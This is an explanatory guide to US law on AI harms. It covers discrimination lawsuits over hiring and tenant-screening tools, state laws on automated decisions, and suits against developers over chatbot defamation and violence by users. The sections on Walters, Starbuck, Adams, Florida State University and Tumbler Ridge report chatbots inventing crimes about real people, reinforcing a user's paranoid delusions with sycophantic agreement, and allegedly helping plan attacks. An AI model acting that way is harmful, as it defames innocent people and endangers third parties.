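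The case may therefore depend on where the data came from. Eightfold looks much like Fannie Mae if it only compares a CV with a job advertisement, but more like a traditional background-check company if it adds information from social media profiles. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that the lawsuit alleges it does add such information. Eightfold says it uses only data that candidates share intentionally or its customers provide. The judge does not appear to have ruled on Eightfold's motion.

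Even if the plaintiffs win on this point, they may not get the $100 to $1,000. The Supreme Court held in *Safeco v. Burr* (2007) that a company does not break the FCRA wilfully if its reading of an unclear provision was reasonable. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2024 that hiring scores could be consumer reports, but withdrew that guidance in May 2025. A ruling against Eightfold would probably help later applicants more than the plaintiffs, because other vendors could no longer argue that the law is unclear.

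### Discrimination without intent

An applicant who suspects bias can rarely show that anyone meant to discriminate. American law also recognises disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice puts a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage. A disparate impact case has three steps under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination based on race, sex, religion and national origin.

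1. The applicant identifies a specific practice and shows that it caused a significant disparity.
2. The employer can answer that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

Suppose a hiring tool selects 300 of 500 white applicants for interviews but only 180 of 500 Black applicants. The rates are 60% and 36%, so Black applicants get interviews three-fifths as often. Under a long-standing rule of thumb, a ratio below four-fifths suggests a disparate impact, although courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. The employer might reply that the tool measures programming skill, which the job requires. The applicant might answer that a short coding test would predict performance just as well and exclude fewer Black applicants.

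A plaintiff who wins a Title VII disparate impact claim can recover back pay and legal fees, and the court can order the employer to hire the applicant or change the practice. Damages for distress and punitive damages are available only for intentional discrimination.

Before suing, she must file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). Filing is free, and she doesn't need a lawyer. The EEOC can investigate, but if it hasn't resolved the charge within 180 days, she can ask for a right-to-sue letter.

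| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| File an EEOC charge | 180 days after the rejection, or 300 in most states because a state agency enforces a similar law |
| Sue under Title VII | 90 days after receiving the right-to-sue letter |
| Sue under the FCRA | Two years after discovering the breach, and no more than five years after it happened |
| Sue under the ECOA | Five years after the breach |

The EEOC deadline is the easiest to miss, because an applicant may need many rejections before she suspects the software.

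### How *Mobley v. Workday* reached the software company

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, a platform that employers use to collect and screen applications. He received no offers. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers.

Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it did not find candidates for its customers. But these laws also treat "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers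 delegate a traditional hiring task to it, such as rejecting candidates, whether software or a person does the task.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers using the tool would not know, so they could not be liable for intentional discrimination, and without agent liability the vendor would not be liable either.

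The judge dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the disparate-impact claims continue. She found it plausible that something in the shared software was responsible for his rejections, because he was turned down for so many jobs at different employers, and often so quickly. The ruling was on his allegations, which he still has to prove.

Later rulings have mostly gone the applicants' way:

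- In May 2025, Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. Workday had objected that the group might number hundreds of millions. U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records her answer that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice."
- In March 2026, she held that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims over age (Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*). She refused Workday an immediate appeal in July.
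- In June 2026, she held that California's civil rights law can apply to Workday directly, even for applicants elsewhere, because Workday allegedly runs the tools from its California headquarters (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*).

The March ruling could be overturned on appeal. Two federal appeals courts in other regions have held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law, HR Dive reports. If the appeals court for California agrees, the federal age claim will fail, though the claims under California law could survive.

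### Whether Workday's applicants can sue together

More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 14 September 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action as well, according to Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026). People had to opt in to the age claim, but a class action would normally include everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out.

Workday opposed the class on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. It argues that customers choose which features to switch on, recruiters make the decisions, and no evidence shows that its AI scored most of the people who joined. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

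If the comparison between employers holds up, it is a serious problem for the applicants, because it suggests many of them would have been rejected anyway. But most applicants for most jobs are rejected, so outcomes alone cannot show whether the software treated some groups worse. The plaintiffs say employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, 100 rejections in a row would be very unusual. Such a run would not show that race or age was the cause, since some applicants are less qualified and some jobs attract far more competition.

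The best evidence would compare how the tools scored different groups. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Workday has tested its tools for bias, but in May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make it hand over the test data. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that she found the data protected by attorney-client privilege because Workday's lawyers had curated it. A company can therefore sometimes keep its most relevant evidence secret by running bias tests through its lawyers.

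An applicant who suspects that a hiring tool rejected her should save the job advertisement, her application and the exact time of each rejection. She can ask the employer which screening features were switched on. Few employers will say, but if she sues, her lawyer will know to request that information first.

### *Louis v. SafeRent* and rental applications

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for a flat in 2021 with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays much of a low-income tenant's rent. The landlord used a SafeRent screening product that gave her a score of 324 and recommended rejecting her. She had a long record of paying rent on time, but the landlord turned her down.

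Louis and other tenants sued in 2022 under the federal Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law. They argued that SafeRent's score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it counted credit history and unrelated debts but ignored vouchers. SafeRent replied that landlords made the decisions. In 2023 a federal judge let the housing discrimination claims against SafeRent continue.

SafeRent settled for $2.275 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a judge approved the deal in November 2024. About $1.175 million was for the tenants and $1.1 million for their lawyers' fees and costs. SafeRent also agreed that for five years it would not score voucher holders anywhere in the United States, or recommend whether to accept them, unless an independent organisation had first checked the scoring system for fairness.

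The restrictions probably matter more than the money because they protect future tenants. The settlement does not bind other courts, but other tenants can use it as a model. Tenants can also start a case more easily than job applicants because they can sue, normally within two years, without first filing a charge.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. An applicant must still file a charge, but she should expect a right-to-sue letter instead of an investigation.

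The practical loss may be smaller than it sounds. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never sued an employer over its use of AI. The agency had filed a brief supporting Mobley. It had also sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over software that rejected older applicants, and settled for $365,000 in 2023, but that software applied a simple age limit.

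The Justice Department went further on 9 June 2026, when its lawyers concluded that the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines were unconstitutional. They argue that an employer who fears liability for unequal results will hire by race to even them out, which is itself discrimination. In their view, an employer needs to show only that a test is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose.

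Former EEOC leaders responded that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, regardless of motive. They called disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). In September, 14 state attorneys general said the doctrine is lawful and that they would keep enforcing it, Mills reports.

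The former officials have the better argument about what the statute requires, since Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. The constitutional question is more open, and only the courts can settle it. Until they do, the Justice Department's opinion does not stop anyone from suing, but it may leave applicants with less evidence. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias, and an employer that stops testing has fewer results for an applicant to find.

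Housing claims have stronger legal support because the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Loan applicants are in a weaker position because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Anyone planning such a claim should check the current version of the rule.

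### State laws on automated decisions

Colorado passed the first broad state law on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it to June 2026 and repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, signed on 14 May 2026, drops the duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms and focuses on what people are told. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says the new law will apply from 1 January 2027 to tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) adds that the start date also depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules.

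A Colorado applicant will be able to get notice before an organisation uses an automated decision tool. If the result is bad for her, she can get a plain-language explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review (Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules*). Both a refusal and a worse interest rate can count as bad results.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, including by using ZIP codes as a stand-in for race. Employers must also tell applicants if they use AI in hiring. An applicant can file a charge with the state's Department of Human Rights within two years and later sue.

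California regulates automated decisions through civil rights rules and privacy rules. The civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply discrimination law to automated hiring tools and require employers to keep the tools' data for four years. A job applicant has three years to complain to the Civil Rights Department and can ask for an immediate right-to-sue notice. The privacy rules apply to larger businesses that let software replace, or largely replace, human decision-making. From January 2027, these businesses must give notice, explain decisions on request and let people opt out. A business can avoid the opt-out by offering an appeal to a human with power to change the result. Hiring tools that work as intended and do not discriminate are also exempt from the opt-out. The privacy rules exempt most data that banks collect for loans, so they will rarely help mortgage applicants.

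Texas prohibits developing or using an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

| Law | Notice | Explanation, appeal or human review | Where to complain | Can she sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Yes | Explanation and human review | Attorney general | Apparently not under this law |
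| Illinois | Yes | No | Department of Human Rights | Yes, after a charge |
| California civil rights rules | No | No | Civil Rights Department | Yes, after a complaint |
| California privacy rules, from January 2027 | Yes | Explanation; an opt-out or appeal, with exceptions | California Privacy Protection Agency | No |
| Texas | Not from private employers | No | Attorney general | No |

Other places have narrower rules. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, Connecticut employers have been unable to use AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026. New York City requires annual bias audits of some hiring tools and ten business days' notice to candidates. The state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", and Mills reports that the city has since issued its first real fines.

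Colorado's law looks the most useful to an applicant who wants to know why she was rejected. An applicant who already has evidence of bias is more helped by the right to sue in Illinois and California.

### Attempts to override the states

The Trump administration wants a single national approach to AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to do that.

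Supporters argue that AI products are sold nationally and that a small company cannot follow fifty sets of rules. They also say laws like Colorado's original one push developers to distort accurate results to make outcomes equal across groups. Opponents reply that Congress has not passed anything to replace the state laws, and that states have long enforced their own consumer and civil rights laws alongside federal ones.

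The argument about cost is a reasonable case for a federal law, but a weaker case for cancelling state laws before one exists. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* describes the federal effort as slow-moving and facing "legal and political headwinds". Even so, Skadden thinks federal pressure probably contributed to Colorado's decision to narrow its law.

### When the employer uses a general-purpose model

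If a recruiter pastes 200 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten, the employer is fully responsible under Title VII, just as if the recruiter had chosen alone. A rejected applicant will want to know whether she can also sue the model's developer.

The developer would compare itself to the maker of a spreadsheet. In her 2024 order, Lin explained that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. The comparison is imperfect because the employer gives the spreadsheet its criterion, while the recruiter let the chatbot decide what "best" means. The chatbot's role is closer to what Workday's tools allegedly do.

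The developer's stronger argument is that no employer delegated hiring to it. Workday sells screening to employers, while the developer sold a general-purpose chatbot and may have banned this use in its terms. A court would probably accept that argument if one recruiter used the chatbot on her own initiative. The argument would be less convincing if the developer advertised the chatbot for screening candidates or built a hiring product itself. If another company built the hiring product on the developer's model, that company is the more obvious agent.

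The other laws are even less likely to apply to the developer. It does not lend money, so it does not have to give reasons for a decision under the ECOA. It does not normally compile reports on people for employers, so it would be hard to classify it as a consumer reporting agency under the FCRA. Colorado's new law requires developers of decision-making technology to give technical documentation to the organisations that use it, according to Tech Jack Solutions, but the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it did not develop such a technology.

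## Suing AI developers in the United States over false statements and injuries

People harmed by a chatbot they never used can sue its developer in an American court for defamation, negligence or selling a defective product. None appears to have won damages at trial. OpenAI won an early defamation case in 2025, but a court refused to dismiss a stronger one against Google in July 2026. Lawsuits over killings by ChatGPT users have produced only preliminary rulings, and their outcomes may depend largely on what OpenAI knew about its product or the user.

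### What a defamation claim requires

State law governs defamation, but the basic requirements are similar across the country. The plaintiff must show that a false and damaging statement about him reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and usually that the statement harmed him.

The degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether they are a public figure. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. A private person, such as the man a chatbot called a thief, generally has to prove only negligence. Many states presume harm when the statement accuses someone of a serious crime, but others, including Tennessee, require evidence of harm.

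### Why OpenAI won *Walters*

Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia over an answer ChatGPT gave the journalist Fred Riehl in May 2023. Riehl had asked for a summary of a lawsuit that did not involve Walters. ChatGPT's summary wrongly described the suit as accusing Walters of fraud and embezzlement.

In May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact, according to Covington (2025). ChatGPT had told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it, and OpenAI warned users about errors. Riehl also admitted that he had not believed the answer (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, 2025).

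Walters also did not show what a careful developer would have done differently, or that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer was probably false. He conceded that he had lost nothing, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages.

The ruling helps developers less than it appears to, because Riehl could check the answer against the real court document, while someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbour has no such source. DW reported that a German court held Google liable for a false AI search summary and rejected the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. Google said it would appeal.

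### Wolf River and Starbuck

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has evidence of loss, which Walters lacked. In late 2024 its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land, former customers explained that they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River blames Google's AI for the statement and sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. If its account is right, readers believed the statement and acted on it. The court does not appear to have decided whether Google is liable.

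Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has evidence of repeated warnings. He first sued Meta in 2025 because its chatbot had falsely said that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Claims Journal (2026) reports that he dropped that case after a settlement under which he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. The case therefore produced no ruling on liability.

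Starbuck sued Google in Delaware that October, and on 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) sets out his allegations. He first complained to Google publicly in December 2023. An employee tried to help him but wrote two months later that she had failed and resigned. He sent Google's legal department written notices on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements he is suing over came after those notices, between 14 August and 17 October. They include accusations of rape and an invented conviction for assault.

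Google argued that Starbuck had not identified who read the statements, shown actual malice or described any real damage. The judge found his allegations sufficient for now, including that two people had approached him about false claims and that he feared someone might attack his family. The judge declined to consider Google's warnings to users because she had no evidence of which users saw them. Delaware law also does not require proof that a reader believed the statement.

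Some of Starbuck's evidence looks weak because it consists of the chatbot's own statements that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google deliberately engineered it to be biased. If the chatbot invented criminal records, it may well have invented these statements too. The judge accepted them only because Delaware courts ask at this stage whether a claim could possibly succeed. Federal courts require a claim to be plausible, so the same complaint might have failed there.

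The notices matter more, although the judge has not seen their contents. Google has said publicly that the claims mostly concern errors in its earlier chatbot, Bard, and that it dealt with those errors in 2023, according to PPC Land. That would not explain false statements from August 2025, if Starbuck can prove that Google's AI made them to other people.

### What a stronger plaintiff would need

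Suppose the man called a thief is a roofer in Ohio. A customer cancels a $9,000 job and texts him that a chatbot mentioned his conviction. He sends the developer the text message, proof that he has no criminal record, and a request for a correction. Two months later, another customer gets the same answer.

| Issue | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who read it | Only the roofer, or friends he asked to test the chatbot | Customers who asked for their own reasons |
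| Whether they believed it | The reader checked and found it false | The customer cancelled because of it |
| Fault | The developer did not know about the error | The developer received a detailed notice and did nothing |
| Warnings | The chatbot told the reader it could not find the information | There was only a general notice that AI makes mistakes |
| Loss | None | A cancelled $9,000 job |

The roofer's own tests can show that the chatbot is still making the accusation, but they are unlikely to count as harm by themselves, because courts often reject claims over statements that the plaintiff arranged for someone to hear. Holmen's complaint under data protection law did not require anyone else to have read the chatbot's statement.

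A person about whom an AI system has made a false statement should send notice of the error to the developer's legal department and to any team that handles safety or corrections. To prove actual malice by a company, a plaintiff must show what the people responsible for the statement knew. A private person does not normally need to prove actual malice, but the same evidence helps show negligence. Plaintiffs should also act quickly, because many states allow only a year to sue for defamation.

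Even if he gave good notice, he could still lose. The developer might show that it promptly added a filter and that the second customer's question was worded in a way the filter missed. A jury could reasonably find that the developer had done enough.

### Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in San Francisco that December. The estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's paranoid delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025).

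The estate's case focuses more on what OpenAI knew about its product than on what it knew about Soelberg. It alleges that the company cut safety testing short to release the model he used, and that the model agreed with users too readily. The claims include negligence, wrongful death and strict liability, which applies to defective products even if the manufacturer was careful. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

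Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate federal case over his suicide. OpenAI argued that this case overlapped too much with the state one, but in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let it continue. The Daily Journal (2026) reported that he found "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve every issue. The ruling did not address whether OpenAI was liable for either death.

The Adams case is now part of a coordinated group of ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The group had twelve cases in February, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Most concern harm to users, such as suicide and delusions. Rulings on whether ChatGPT is a defective product could help or hurt the Adams estate,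 but the users' cases will not determine what OpenAI owes to someone who never used ChatGPT.

### The Florida State University shooting

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The widow of one victim and Reese Gourley, who was injured, have each sued OpenAI in federal court. Gourley's suit, filed in August 2026, also names more than a dozen affiliated companies and alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, according to *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack* (Sutton, 2026).

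OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give anyone a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also relies on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The widow responds that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The court does not appear to have ruled on these arguments.

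### Tumbler Ridge

The clearest evidence of what OpenAI knew is in the cases over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people there, six of them at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 but did not tell the police, and she opened another account. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

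Families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in federal court in California. *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026) reports that school staff and students filed 30 more in September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The province has since sued OpenAI too. The central claim is that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter.

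OpenAI wants the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting heard in British Columbia. It argues that the cases involve the province's police, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and that the witnesses and records are there (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The argument is serious because American courts give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. The plaintiffs can answer that OpenAI decided in California whether to call the police.

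Where the cases are heard could greatly affect how much the families receive. British Columbia's wrongful death law does not compensate families for grief, and Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. California juries can award large sums for the loss of a relative's companionship. But a California judge could keep the cases and still apply British Columbia's law.

The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, does not appear to have decided where the cases belong. On 3 December she ordered the release of most of the shooter's chats with ChatGPT, but withheld for now those about making weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued that a federal law on the privacy of electronic communications protected the chats, but she found that the company had not shown the law applied to ChatGPT. Other victims could cite that finding when they ask for a user's chats.

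### A court order before anyone is hurt

A woman has won a temporary order against OpenAI over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. She sued in April 2026 because she feared that he would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her after his recent release from a mental health facility. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. A San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chats, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Her lawyer said that OpenAI had refused to act for months.

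The order did not decide whether OpenAI owed her compensation. But it suggests that someone who can identify a dangerous user should report him to the developer in writing and, if the danger is immediate, ask a court for help. If the developer ignores the report and the user attacks that person, the developer will struggle to argue that it could not have known of the danger.

### Whether a developer owes a stranger a duty

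Someone suing for negligence must show that the developer owed them a duty of care. In California, everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others, but people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else. OpenAI therefore benefits if a court sees its conduct as a failure to warn, while plaintiffs do better if they can show that ChatGPT made the attack more likely.

The plaintiffs' best precedent may be *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975). A Los Angeles radio station offered a prize to the first listener to find its travelling disc jockey, and two teenagers racing to reach him forced another driver off the road, killing him. California's Supreme Court held the station liable because its broadcast had created the danger. Like Suzanne Adams, the man who died had no connection with the company being sued.

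Developers can cite *Modisette v. Apple* (2018). A driver using Apple's FaceTime video-calling app crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. The family argued that Apple should have blocked people from using the app while driving, but a California appeal court held that Apple owed them no duty. The Adams case is closer to the radio contest, because ChatGPT allegedly encouraged Soelberg's belief that his mother was plotting against him, while FaceTime only carried the driver's call.

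The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a harder argument because they say OpenAI should have reported a user. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. OpenAI can answer that it is not a therapist, that it has hundreds of millions of users, and that a broad duty to report them would send police to the homes of many innocent people. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI had already found the user's account alarming enough to ban.

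OpenAI has since promised better detection of banned users who return and procedures for referring threats to police, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). Federal rules of evidence generally prevent plaintiffs from using such improvements to prove earlier negligence, but plaintiffs may be able to use them if OpenAI claims that reporting threats was not feasible.

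### When the user commits the crime

A developer will argue that the killer, not the chatbot, caused the deaths. A crime by someone else can break the chain of causation, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock in a building with frequent burglaries cannot escape liability simply by blaming the burglar.

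Whether the developer could have foreseen an attack is therefore likely to depend on what the chats contained. A student who asks when a campus building is busiest could be looking for a quiet place to study, but the same question is much more alarming after hours of messages about shooting people. If only software processed those messages, the court will also have to decide whether the developer should have known what was in them. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy, which also features in the LASST case against OpenAI, does not stop a developer from blaming a human attacker.

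Plaintiffs must also show that the chatbot helped cause the harm. OpenAI can point to an attacker's mental illness, access to guns and earlier contact with police. Evidence that ChatGPT suggested a target or solved a practical problem would support causation more strongly than evidence that it only failed to discourage him.

The bystander whose computer a hacker wiped faces the same difficulty. If the hacker could have found identical code with an ordinary web search, the bystander will struggle to prove that the chatbot's help mattered.

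### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability would help people injured by a chatbot's users because they would not have to prove the developer was careless. California has allowed bystanders to bring strict liability claims since *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), in which a defective car injured people in another vehicle. But these claims must involve a product, and American courts have often refused to treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a guide to wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the book's contents were not a product.

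Plaintiffs therefore focus on design, such as a model's tendency to agree with users, its memory of earlier chats or its failure to end a dangerous conversation. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida accepted this approach in a mother's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

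The distinction between a product's design and its words is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the design affects the words. It seems fair when the complaint is that a safeguard failed across many conversations, and less so when the complaint is about one bad sentence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids the problem by classing software as a product. In the United States, plaintiffs who lose this argument can still claim negligence.

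### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provides. Facebook can normally rely on it when a user posts a lie, but a chatbot's false accusation is different because the company's own system generates the words. The law professor Eugene Volokh has argued that Section 230 does not protect such output, a view he discusses in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Delaware judge to dismiss Starbuck's case.

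Developers have a better argument when a chatbot quotes or links to someone else's page. If a newspaper wrongly called the roofer a thief and the chatbot copied that sentence, Section 230 might protect the developer. It probably would not if the chatbot added a conviction the newspaper never mentioned. No federal appeals court seems to have settled which chatbot statements Section 230 covers.

The First Amendment limits defamation claims through the rules on fault. In injury cases, developers argue more broadly that a chatbot's answers are speech, and that people have a right to receive them even on violent subjects. Courts have often protected films, games and books that allegedly inspired crimes. Making developers pay whenever a user misused information could also lead them to block answers that novelists, historians and doctors need.

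But the protection has limits. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual that a murderer had followed closely. For the purposes of its motion, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals, a concession an AI company is unlikely to make.

Plaintiffs can answer that a chatbot adapts its advice to one person. A lawsuit described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" to murder her husband. If that is true, the plan resembles help from an accomplice more than a book. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case was not ready to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but that was an early ruling.

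### Why the user's contract does not bind the victim

Suzanne Adams's estate is suing over harm to her, so an arbitration clause in her son's agreement with OpenAI should not force her estate out of court. Her son's estate is in a weaker position because it is suing over harm to him, and he was a user. A victim who has her own account may face the same dispute over the account's terms as Ashley St. Clair.

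### Bills and frontier-safety laws

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. It would let individuals sue developers over defective design or inadequate warnings and stop developers from using contracts to waive those rights. It does not appear to have become law and, like the DEFIANCE Act, will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

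Supporters say liability would give developers a reason to test their products properly before release. Critics worry it would burden small and open-source developers, who cannot control what others do with their models. The bill would settle whether a chatbot is a product, but families would probably still have to show that a defect contributed to the deaths along with the attacker.

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, but neither gives victims a right to sue for a breach.

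| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents | Similar |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Can victims sue under it? | No | No |

SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, including those in which a developer's loss of control over a frontier model causes death or bodily injury. An injured bystander could make such a report, but one who lost only files probably could not.

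Developers' published safety frameworks may be more useful to victims. If a developer promised to monitor for dangerous users and then ignored its alerts, a plaintiff can use that promise as evidence of what reasonable care required. The developer can reply that its framework deals with catastrophes, such as attacks that kill more than 50 people, and was not meant to set the standard of care for every violent conversation.
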